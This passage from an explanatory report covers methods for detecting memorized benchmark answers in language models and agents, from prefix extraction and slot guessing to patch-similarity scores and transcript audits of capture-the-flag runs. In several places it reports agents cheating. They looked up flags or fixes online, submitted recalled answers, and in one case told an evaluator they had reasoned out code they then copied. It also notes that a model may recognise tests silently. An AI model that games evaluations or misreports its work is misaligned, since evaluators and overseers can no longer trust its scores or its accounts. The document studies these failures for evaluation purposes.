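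## Getting a model to reproduce the answer

A model that reproduces a canary has memorized a random string, which may have come from a page with no test items on it. Evaluators can check for memorized answers more directly by prompting the model to reproduce them, a method called extraction. Extraction needs only the model's written output, so outsiders can try it on commercial models.

### Extraction with a prefix

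Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give a widely used definition. A text s is **extractable with k tokens of context** if:

1. the training data contains a passage of k tokens followed directly by s; and
2. a model that receives those k tokens, and always picks the most probable next token, goes on to write s exactly.

Suppose a CTF write-up in the training data contains the words "The final flag is", followed by the flag. If the model completes those four words with the right flag, the flag is extractable with four words of context.

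A short prompt can miss about half of the memorized text that a longer one would reveal. Carlini and colleagues tested whether GPT-Neo, a family of open models, could reproduce 50-token endings from its training data. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33 percent of the endings after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450. The sample deliberately included many texts that appeared repeatedly in the training data, so these figures don't measure how much of that data the model had memorized.

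### Repeated attempts

This definition allows a single attempt, which can miss text that the model would produce on another try. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a 12-billion-parameter model got the first 36 tokens of a memorized ending right but ranked the correct 37th token second. Because the model's most probable token was chosen at each step, its output departed from the memorized text at that point. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole ending, so an evaluator would need about six attempts on average.

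If p is the chance of producing the text in one attempt, then 1 − p is the chance of missing it, and n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the text appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of reproducing a text on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. An evaluator who tries 100 times therefore has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing the text. Raising the chance of seeing it to 95 percent takes 299 attempts.

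An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't have to sample, because multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens gives p, the chance that one attempt reproduces the text. Hayes and colleagues used this method on emails from the training data of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Picking the most probable token each time reproduced 1.3 percent of the emails' endings, but enough random attempts would have reproduced about 9 percent.

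The formula also applies to evaluations that run an agent several times and count any success. If an agent recalls a flag in 5 percent of its runs, it has a 40 percent chance of submitting that flag at least once in ten runs.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination. It had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was the task mentioned earlier, where GPT-5.2 supplied a parameter, `edit_only`, that the hidden tests required but the description didn't call for. Its reasoning included the remark that Django, the web framework in question, had "maybe added" the parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the right version was 4.1. This is unusually good evidence that recall affected a score, because the model recalled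 the parameter while working on the task and needed it to pass.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the tests and the gold patch, which is the human-written fix that serves as the reference answer.
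2. GPT-5 then had 15 turns in which to get details of the task out of the model. It could change the instructions and the question, and even write the opening words of the model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could adapt its next question to what had worked.
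4. In cases of strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much of the answer in its questions.

OpenAI then reviewed the strong examples by hand and published one for each model.

GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced the fix for a task about Django logins. GPT-5 had given it the task's ID and a fragment of the description, which said that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2-Chat named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that the fix had added, `if username is None or password is None` followed by `return`, although the fragment hadn't mentioned passwords.

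GPT-5.2-Chat put the two lines in the wrong place, although OpenAI calls its answer the exact gold patch. They come before the code that looks for a username under a custom field name, rather than after it as in the real fix, so this version would reject valid logins that use such a field.

Gemini 3 Flash gave the most convincing example. From the ID `django__django-11099` alone, it described the bug, which allowed usernames to end with a line break, and reproduced both corrected lines. Programming skill could not have supplied the answer, because nothing about the number 11099 suggests usernames.

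Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. OpenAI presents this as recall of the fix, but the fix deleted those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and an agent attempting the task could have read them in its copy of the code. The quotation shows that the model had memorized part of Astropy, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had seen the solution.

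OpenAI also ran the procedure on SWE-bench Pro and found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This may partly be because fixes in SWE-bench Pro tend to be longer and so harder to reproduce in full.

The post gives examples but no contamination rate for any model, so a reader can't tell how many tasks GPT-5 got strong results on or which of the three models had memorized the most.

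### Rates from a later study

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for SWE-bench Verified, based on questioning by human experts. The experts split each task description into pieces and revealed them to the model one round at a time, from broad to specific. The model also had the task's ID but couldn't see the code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its reply for correct details that weren't in the prompt.

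Every model evaluated showed what the researchers considered clear evidence of leakage on more than 65 percent of the tasks. Each model recalled specific content from the patch or the tests on more than 18 percent of the tasks.

The lower figure is more informative because the higher one also counts cases where the model only named the right file or function, or described how the fix works. A programmer who knows Django well can often do that from a description of the bug. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and others in which models gave correct file paths up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but up to 53 percent for files outside the benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not describe such a comparison for their questioning, so the share of the 65 percent that reflects leaked tasks is unknown.

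### Slot guessing

Multiple-choice tests allow a simpler form of extraction. In slot guessing, the evaluator hides a wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. A model can find the right answer from subject knowledge alone, but it usually can't reproduce the exact wording of a wrong one that way.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this with six models on 513 questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test. The models also had to fill in a missing word from each question. On average:

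| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the hidden option exactly | 14.2% |
| Matched at least half of the hidden option's tokens | 45.8% |
| Reproduced the missing word exactly | 47.4% |
| Flagged as contaminated by a partial option match or the missing word | 72.5% |

Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the models have memorized the vast majority of the questions. This is a big overstatement, because they compare the results with random guessing. A model that understands English can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and it can guess some missing wrong options just as easily. For example, if the options are Mercury, Venus, Earth and a blank, the blank is probably Mars.

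Reddy and Karmakar's results for DeepSeek-R1 are also suspicious. The model never reproduced an option or a word exactly, but had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6 percent. They interpret this as a distinct kind of memorization, but a scoring problem seems more likely, since long replies could produce partial matches but no exact ones. In another of their experiments, the model answered only 29 percent of MMLU questions correctly, barely better than chance, which also suggests a problem with how its replies were scored.

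New questions provide a much better baseline. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated questions on machine learning and finance from textbooks and compared them with questions from three public benchmarks. They used only questions with short or mathematical options, so that it was reasonable to require an exact match. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly filled in far fewer of the hidden options in the new questions than in the public ones, but they did get some right. Islam and colleagues suspect that those options followed a pattern.

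Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, which probably made the options easier for those two models to guess. The true gap between old and new questions may therefore be larger than the measured one. But the two sets could also differ in how predictable their options are, so the gap doesn't measure only memorization.

The method also applies to longer texts. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that check chip designs, hid 120 passages from its task specifications and gave four models one guess at each. Each model exactly recovered between 0 and 5 percent of the passages, which *DVBench* takes as evidence of low contamination risk. However, one guess is a weak test, because a model with a 1 percent chance of reproducing a passage would almost always miss it.

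### Why a failed extraction doesn't show absence

A model may have memorized a text that it almost never produces. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would continue passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. Their baseline was a newer book by the same author that couldn't have been in the training data. Passages covering 68.5 percent of the older book had a higher probability than anything in the newer book's original text. But only 12.3 percent of the older book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other passages would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

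This gap helps explain why an earlier study of small models found no correlation between how easily membership inference detected a text and how easily the model could reproduce it.

Later training can also suppress recitation without removing the memory. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B readily recited books, while the version trained to follow instructions hardly did. Fine-tuning on one novelist's work brought most of the recitation back. Later training can reduce factual recall too. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports scores of 0.68 for a base model and 0.57 for its instruction-tuned version in a competition that required models to list facts from memory. Evaluators outside the company can rarely test the base version of a commercial model.

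Safety training may also lead a model to refuse to repeat an exploit or a biology answer that it has memorized, and a careless evaluator could record the refusal as a failure to recall it.

The prompt may also lack whatever would trigger the memory. During a real attempt, an agent reads thousands of lines of the original code, which may work as a long prefix. GPT-5.2 came up with `edit_only` during such an attempt, and might not have done so if given only a task ID.

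### Why a successful extraction can mislead

A model can repeat almost any answer that its prompt contains, whether or not it has seen the answer before. Subtler hints in the prompt can have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and found one that was shorter than the quotation itself. An earlier paper had treated finding such a prompt as proof of memorization. But the same search worked for a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

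OpenAI's audit is open to a similar objection, because GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to find a question that worked. The second judge would probably detect a quote from the patch, but it might miss a series of questions that narrowed down the possibilities.

A model may also reproduce a short answer because it is easy to predict, not because the model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 percent of the old passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent recall. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the old passages and only one new passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

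The two lines that GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced would be fairly weak evidence of memorization on their own, because they contain only about a dozen tokens and checking for a missing username or password is common in code. A CTF flag with 16 random hexadecimal digits is just as short, but a model has only about a 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ chance of guessing it. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the answer is to predict, and length is only a rough guide to that.

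Even when a model completes a long text word for word, that doesn't prove the text was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, identified 50-token texts that a model could complete, removed them from its training data, and trained it again from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40 percent of them. They traced these completions to near-copies that the filter had missed and to simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. When they also removed every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target text, the model could still complete about 1 percent.

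An evaluator counts near-copies of an answer as contamination anyway, so only the predictable patterns would be false alarms.

### Controls for extraction

The most useful control is to repeat the whole procedure on items newer than the model's training data. For OpenAI's audit, this would mean giving GPT-5 the answers to new coding tasks and having it question the same models for 15 turns, with the same judges. Any success on the new tasks must come from hints or competence.

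Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test for single items. They score each item, for example by the model's probability of producing the answer. They calculate a p-value as in the simplest test of a benchmark's order, but with new items in place of shuffled orders. If one of 99 new items scores as high as the suspect item, the p-value is 2/100. With 40 new items, about the size of Cybench, the p-value can't be lower than 1/41, or 2.4 percent. An evaluator who tests 500 clean items at the 1 percent level should expect about five false alarms.

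The second control is to run the procedure on **a model known not to have seen the items**, for example because its training ended before they existed. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompts they had taken from GPT-Neo's training data. GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text, correctly completed about 6 percent of the texts, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size correctly completed 40 percent.

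This control can also test whether the questions contain hints. An evaluator could put the questions that worked on the suspect model to the unexposed one. If the unexposed model also produces the patch, the questions contained too much of the answer.

Each control has a weakness. New tasks may be harder to guess than old ones, and an older model may be worse at guessing. Using both makes it possible to correct for this. Suppose an evaluator gets these extraction rates:

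| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model, trained after the old tasks appeared | 40% | 15% |
| Older model, trained before any of the tasks appeared | 12% | 10% |

The suspect model scores 25 points higher on the old tasks. The older model scores 2 points higher on them, although it has seen neither set, so the old tasks are probably slightly easier to guess. That leaves about 23 points as the estimated effect of exposure. This assumes the difference in difficulty is the same for both models, which may not be true if one is much more capable.

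New items can also contain old material. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent novel, as the control for *The Hunger Games*, and had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model already knew. A new hacking challenge may reuse code from an old one. If the evaluator leaves such items among the controls, the baseline will be too high and the test will miss some memorization.

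## Checking how an agent reached its answer

Extraction can show that a model has memorized an answer, but not that it used the answer during the test. To find that out, evaluators can study the work an agent submitted, such as a code fix, or the transcript of what it did. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, a transcript can run to dozens of pages and typically contains the task instructions, the agent's comments, its tool calls (such as the commands it ran) and the tools' output.

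### Fixes that resemble the developers' own

In a patching test, an agent must write a fix, or patch, for a security flaw in a piece of software. The SEC-bench benchmark has 300 such tasks, based on publicly known flaws in C or C++ software, so the developers' own patches may be in the training data. Each task includes an input that crashes the program, and the agent passes if its patch stops the crash. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 percent of the tasks.

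Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, tried to find out how many of these patches the models had memorized. They introduced DiffBLEU, which measures how closely an agent's patch matches the developers' patch:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × T + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D.

Each term is a score between 0 and 1:

- **T** measures how many short sequences of tokens in the agent's patch also appear in the developers' patch.
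- **K** does the same but gives more weight to programming keywords, such as `if` and `while`.
- **S** compares the grammatical structure of the code in and around the two patches.
- **D** compares how values pass from one variable to another in that code.

Before calculating T and K, the method removes comments, replaces literal values such as error messages with placeholders, and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorized if its score is above 0.75. Two patches that make identical changes get 0.6 from the first two terms, so S and D must average more than 0.375 for their score to exceed 0.75.

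They gave the tasks to three models, first alone and then as agents. The table gives the share of patches above the threshold.

| Model | Alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents gather more of the relevant code, which helps the underlying model recall the developers' patch.

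### Recalling a fix or working it out

This explanation is plausible because the GPT-Neo experiments showed that longer prompts bring out more memorized text. But an agent with more information is also more likely to work out the correct fix, which may be the one the developers chose.

The comparison can't separate these explanations because the agents had several advantages. A model working alone saw only the part of the code that the developers had changed, plus some definitions, and couldn't run anything. An agent could explore the whole codebase, run the crashing input and revise its patch until the crash stopped. More of the agents' patches probably worked, and a working patch is more likely than a failed one to resemble the developers' patch.

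Many of the flaws also have an obvious fix. In OpenEXR, an image library, Codex and the developers added the same boundary check in the same place. Shen and colleagues present this as a possible sign of contamination, but a boundary check is also a standard fix for this kind of flaw. Crash reports often indicate the right place too, since in 208 of the 300 tasks the developers' fix is in a function that the report lists.

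DiffBLEU also removes comments before it compares the patches, which discards some of the best evidence of memorization. Two programmers working independently may well add the same check, but they are unlikely to write the same long comment.

The researchers checked the threshold against the judgment of human reviewers, who assessed whether patches were similar, not whether the model had recalled them. The reviewers, three security researchers, labelled 100 patches that another model, Kimi K2.6, had written for a separate set of flaws. No patch above the threshold was a false positive, and the reviewers considered only 1.1 percent of those below it substantially similar to the developers' patch. That is one miss among about 90 patches, which leaves only about ten above the threshold to support the finding of no false positives.

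On PatchBench, the team's own benchmark of altered tasks, at most 1.4 percent of any agent's patches exceeded the threshold. This would be expected if the agents had relied on memory in SEC-bench, but the new tasks are also harder. About 40 percent of the patches scored zero because they changed a different part of the code from the reference fix, so they couldn't have matched it whichever explanation is right.

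The 25 percent figure is therefore the share of patches that closely resemble the developers', and it is unknown how many of these the models recalled. Shen and colleagues say they did not set out to identify memorized training data. As with extraction, a better test would include new items, in this case flaws that developers fixed after the models' training ended. If about the same share of the agents' patches for those flaws exceeded the threshold, there would be no sign of recall.

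A low DiffBLEU score isn't evidence of skill either, because the agent may have stopped the crash without fixing the flaw. One SEC-bench task involves mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The mistake is in the compiler, but the program crashes later, when it runs the compiled code. The agent added a check at the point of the crash, which was enough to pass, although similar operations could still trigger the flaw. This seems common. In 92 tasks, the developers' fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, and in 64 percent of those, Codex changed one of the listed functions.

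### Copied comments and other distinctive details

Details that don't affect how the code works are better evidence of recall, because the task gives an agent no reason to reproduce them. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit by Endor Labs, a security vendor that tests whether coding agents write code that is both functional and secure. The company confirmed 182 cases of what it counts as cheating and attributed 137 of them to recall from training. Some agents reproduced comments hundreds of characters long. Others copied typos or included the official identifier of a vulnerability that the task never mentioned.

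These details are hard to explain as two programmers independently reaching the same solution. But a model that remembers how a fix works can write it in its own style with new comments, and looking for such details would miss that recall. The post also gives no error rate for the audit, so 137 is the company's own count rather than a measured rate of recall.

### Anthropic's filter for memorized patches

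Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a filter that looks for both kinds of evidence, similar code and distinctive details. The company applied it to SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. The procedure is as follows:

1. A Claude model compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model had memorized it. Word-for-word code counts as evidence if the problem could have been solved in other ways, and so do distinctive comments. Anthropic instructs the auditor to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.
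2. A simpler rule flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch.
3. If any attempt by any of the compared models looks memorized, Anthropic removes that problem for all of them.
4. Anthropic recalculates every model's score on the remaining problems, and repeats this for every possible threshold on the auditor's estimate.

Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 removed 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The smallest lead before filtering was 9.5 points, on SWE-bench Multilingual, so at least 6 points remained on every benchmark. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every threshold, and Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain its improvement.

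Trying every threshold is better than choosing one, because it shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice. But it can't correct for memorization that the auditor misses. If a model remembers the idea behind a fix but writes its own code, the auditor may assign a near-zero probability of memorization, and the problem then stays in the analysis at almost every threshold. The auditor might have missed GPT-5.2's recall of the `edit_only` parameter in this way, because the hidden tests required the parameter and any passing patch would contain it.

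The conclusion is also about one model's lead over the other, which would stay the same if recalling memorized answers raised both scores equally. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it usually matters more whether a model can do the task at all, and a stable lead doesn't show that.

As Anthropic put the flagged problems back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same, which the company considers consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems. But skill could produce the same pattern. A patch that closely matches the gold patch nearly always passes, so the filter tends to flag problems that at least one model solved. If Mythos Preview worked out a hard problem and happened to arrive at the developers' solution, the filter might flag that problem too.

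In one case, the model worked out, built and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch, reproducing its exact helper functions. An auditor that saw only the final patch would reasonably call it memorized, but the transcript shows that the model could also solve the problem without the gold patch.

Two system cards from June 2026 add no new filtered results. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports 95.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, up from 93.9 percent for Mythos Preview, and refers readers to the earlier card for its memorization screening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also refers readers to the earlier card. The earlier results don't show how much these newer models have memorized. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held after it excluded problems with signs of memorization. The blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable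 SWE-bench Pro Scores*, complains that the company still published the unfiltered score and didn't say which problems its screens had flagged.

### Tracing a flag to its source

Submitted work says much less in a capture-the-flag challenge, because the flag is the same string however the agent got it. The evidence has to come from the transcript. For Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, the deciding question is whether the agent carried out an attack before the flag first appeared. Their method, CTF-Abacus, works as follows:

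1. **Put the actions in order.** The tested agents consisted of a planner and several helpers, so the method merges their records into one sequence of actions and results.
2. **Label each action.** A language model assigns it a phase of a standard security test, such as gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting them, along with a specific technique.
3. **Find the key events.** The method searches the transcript for the flag's first appearance and its submission. A language model judges which action, if any, was the first real exploit.
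4. **Classify the source.** If the flag came from the target after an exploit, the run counts as a genuine solve. The other main categories are a flag that appeared in the environment without a demonstrated exploit, one from an outside source, and one that appeared only in the agent's reasoning.
5. **Send unclear cases to people.** Human experts examined all 127 flags that appeared only in reasoning and decided whether the agent had derived, recalled or guessed them.

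The researchers ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the transcripts separately, to limit the effect of a judge's bias towards models from its own company. The table gives the results for the 1,056 recovered flags, mostly according to the Claude judge.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed an attack first | 770 | 72.9% |
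| Derived it by reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues call the last three rows, which total 16.2 percent, unsupported. Within these rows, exposed flags were about nine times as common as recall and lookup combined. The human experts attributed only nine flags to recall.

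This looks very different from Endor Labs' audit, where recall accounted for three quarters of the confirmed cases. The results differ partly because the methods detect different things. A copied comment can reveal a remembered patch even if the agent also tested the patch properly. CTF-Abacus counts a flag as recalled only if the model produced the flag itself from memory, so an agent that remembers how to break into a server and then does so gets credit for a genuine solve.

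Milner and colleagues also rescored the models, counting only flags that followed an executed attack. Every model's score fell, by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. This scoring rule is too strict as a measure of skill because it gives no credit for flags the agent derived by reasoning. In a reverse-engineering challenge called rev-76, for example, all six models worked out the flag by reasoning, without running the intended attack.

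An agent that finds the flag exposed in a file doesn't need to attack anything, so the run doesn't show that the model lacked the skill. Counting the run as a failure could understate the risk, so the best response is to remove the exposed copy and run the challenge again.

### When the target is unreachable

Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0 percent, but problems with the test setup may have contributed. In one run on a Cybench web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target, so it found a write-up in the organizers' public code repository and took the flag from it. When a target is unreachable, any flag the agent submits must come from another source. The median model recovered only 36 percent of the Cybench flags, although the older Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. The agents had a limit of $3 per attempt, which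 may explain part of the difference.

A similar failure exposed a clear case of recall on another benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download and run a program to get the flag, but the download failed repeatedly. The agent then called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag. If the download had worked, the agent might have run the program as intended, and nobody would have learned that it had memorized the answer.

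An evaluator can create this situation deliberately by removing something the agent needs. Anthropic did so with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Without tools or extended reasoning, Mythos Preview still answered 24.0 percent of the questions correctly. Some of these answers contained long chains of deduction, so Anthropic also examined responses of up to 5,000 tokens separately. Of these, 15.1 percent were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization.

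For a hacking challenge, the evaluator could switch off the target server and block the agent's internet access. If the flag is stored only on the server, an agent that still submits it must have memorized it, or guessed it if it is predictable. This test wouldn't reveal a memorized method, because the agent can't use a remembered exploit while the server is off.

### Answers found online

CAISI searched the transcripts of its own evaluations and found several lookups like Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-5 solved Cybench challenges with an online flag or walkthrough three times, and the older OpenAI model o3 did so once. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for "HTB", which is part of the flag's format, and submitted the result. CAISI found no such cases among the other models it checked. It also discovered that some agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration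 file.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. In two tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code in which developers had already fixed the bug. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later changes in the code's version history, but CAISI found no case where the model had seen the official fix for the task it was working on.

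Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model in its analysis of flag guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Failed attempts don't raise scores, so an evaluator who examines only the successful runs won't see them. They can still be a sign that an agent may exploit a leak if there is one.

To search so many transcripts, CAISI built a tool that gives each one to three language models, with a description of the task and examples of cheating. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, gives a justification and cites the relevant messages (CAISI, 2025). CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People then confirmed the successful cases, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheating that all three models missed.

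CAISI warns that reviewers who read only a sample of transcripts may miss rare behaviour. If an agent looks up the answer in 1 percent of its runs, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no example. Simple automatic searches don't solve the problem. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword search on the command that first produced the flag, and it matched 28.2 percent of cases where the flag followed a real attack and 29.0 percent of the unsupported ones. The same command can be part of a proper analysis in one challenge and reveal an exposed flag in another, so the reviewer has to know what came before it.

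### Errors by the judges

Language models make mistakes as judges, and some cases are hard even for people. Security researchers rechecked 92 of the CTF-Abacus runs without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7 percent of the verdicts of no demonstrated exploit. If those rates held across the study, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves and 20 of the 151 exposed flags would be in the wrong category. Correcting them would lower the share of genuine solves only from 73 to 70 percent, but those 50 solves would be about three times the number of recall and lookup cases combined. The study is therefore much better evidence that most flags followed an attack than that recall was rare.

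Some disagreement comes from the challenges themselves. In an easy forensics challenge, finding readable text in a file may be the intended solution, and a judge could mistake it for a shortcut. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always resolve such cases.

The agent's own account can also mislead a judge. In one of Endor Labs' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair Mako, a Python library, and found a working version of the faulty function among the installed files. It wrote that this version confirmed "the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", then copied the function character for character. Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the transcript. A judge that read only the agent's explanation might have counted this as a genuine solution.

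### Recall that leaves no record

Evaluators may not see the model's full reasoning. OpenAI could tell that GPT-5.2 remembered the `edit_only` parameter because its reasoning mentioned the version of Django that introduced the parameter. Commercial services often give outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which might leave out that detail.

Even a complete record may not show how an agent reached its answer. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic's measurements of the model's internal activity also indicate that it is sometimes aware of being tested without mentioning it. A model could probably also recognize a familiar challenge without saying so.

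The hardest case is an agent that uses a remembered method to carry out a real attack. In MOTP, the Cybench challenge with the one-time codes, an agent might recall from a write-up that the server accepts "true" in place of a code. It would then read the source code, log in, send "true" and receive the flag. CTF-Abacus would classify this as a genuine solve, because the agent executed an attack and the flag came from the target. The agent's actions could be identical to those of one that had found the fault itself.

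The order of an agent's actions sometimes reveals that it had memorized the answer. If it logs in with the right username and password before opening the file that contains them, it must have got them from somewhere else. Sending "true" before reading the faulty comparison would be weaker evidence, because experienced hackers often try values of the wrong type. If the agent reads every file first, as a careful one would, the order of its actions doesn't show whether it had memorized the answer.

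## Rewritten, transplanted and new test items

An agent that remembers how to break into MOTP may leave the same transcript as one that works it out, but the two would behave differently if the evaluator changed the server. The most direct test of transfer is therefore to change a task's answer while keeping the skill it requires. A model should fail the new version if it had only memorized the old answer, and pass if it can also do the task.

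### What to change

Evaluators can change a question's meaning or only its wording. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains what to expect in each case. If a small edit changes the correct answer, a model that reasons should give the new answer, while one that relies on memory may still give the old one. If the edit changes only the wording, a model that reasons should still be right, but one that relies on memory may fail. Edits that change the correct answer usually give better evidence, because a model can answer a reworded question correctly from memory.

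In a hacking challenge, the evaluator also has to decide which part of the answer to change. The table shows how three changes to MOTP would affect an agent that has memorized only the flag, one that has memorized the published commands, and one that can find such faults itself.

| Change to MOTP | Memorized flag | Memorized commands | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variable names | Passes | Passes | Passes |
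| New flag | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| New flag, new password and a different fault in the code check | Fails | Fails | Passes |

In the last version, the server might compare only as many digits as the user sends, and so accept an empty code. Finding this fault probably takes about as much skill as finding the original one, but nobody can be sure without testing it. Larger changes make memorized answers less useful, but are also more likely to change the difficulty.

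### Rewording

Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o write two new versions of MMLU questions. One used entirely different words. The other replaced the names of key subjects with descriptions, so "Shakespeare", for example, would become "the author of *Hamlet*". They assume that a model relying purely on reasoning would do equally well on all the versions. This assumption is unreasonable for the second version, because the model first has to work out who or what is being described.

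Even a large fall in accuracy on altered items doesn't show that a model had memorized the originals. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) altered items from tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell as much on items whose text appeared in OLMo's pretraining data as on items whose text did not.

The results depended heavily on the benchmark. In MNLI, superficial features of the second sentence give away many of the answers, and the alterations left those features in place. ANLI was designed to avoid such clues, and every system's score on it fell close to chance once the nouns were removed. A model can therefore pass an altered item by using a leftover clue, or fail it because the edit removed information needed to answer it.

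*MemoReason* (2026) has a partial safeguard against this problem. It replaced the real people and things in documents with fictitious ones, then asked questions about the documents. When the replacement changed the answer, all nine models did significantly worse than on the original documents. When the answer stayed the same, the change in score ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. If the unfamiliar names had only made the documents harder to read, scores should have fallen about equally on both kinds of question. The models therefore seem to have relied partly on what they already knew, although the two kinds of question may also differ in other ways.

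### Families of hacking challenges

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) altered the code of hacking challenges. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, takes a challenge written in Python and produces a "family" of 24 versions, including the original. The changes don't affect what the program does, so the same exploit works on every version, and the tool runs a known solution to confirm this.

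They made families from 2 Cybench challenges and 14 from Intercode, where the challenges are mostly easier. They then tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs per version.

| Version of the code | Runs that captured the flag |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| One kind of useless code or comment added | 88.5–97.0% |
| Four kinds added together | 64.0% |
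| Four kinds added, plus new names | 55.7% |
| Scrambled and compressed by an obfuscation tool, with or without other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

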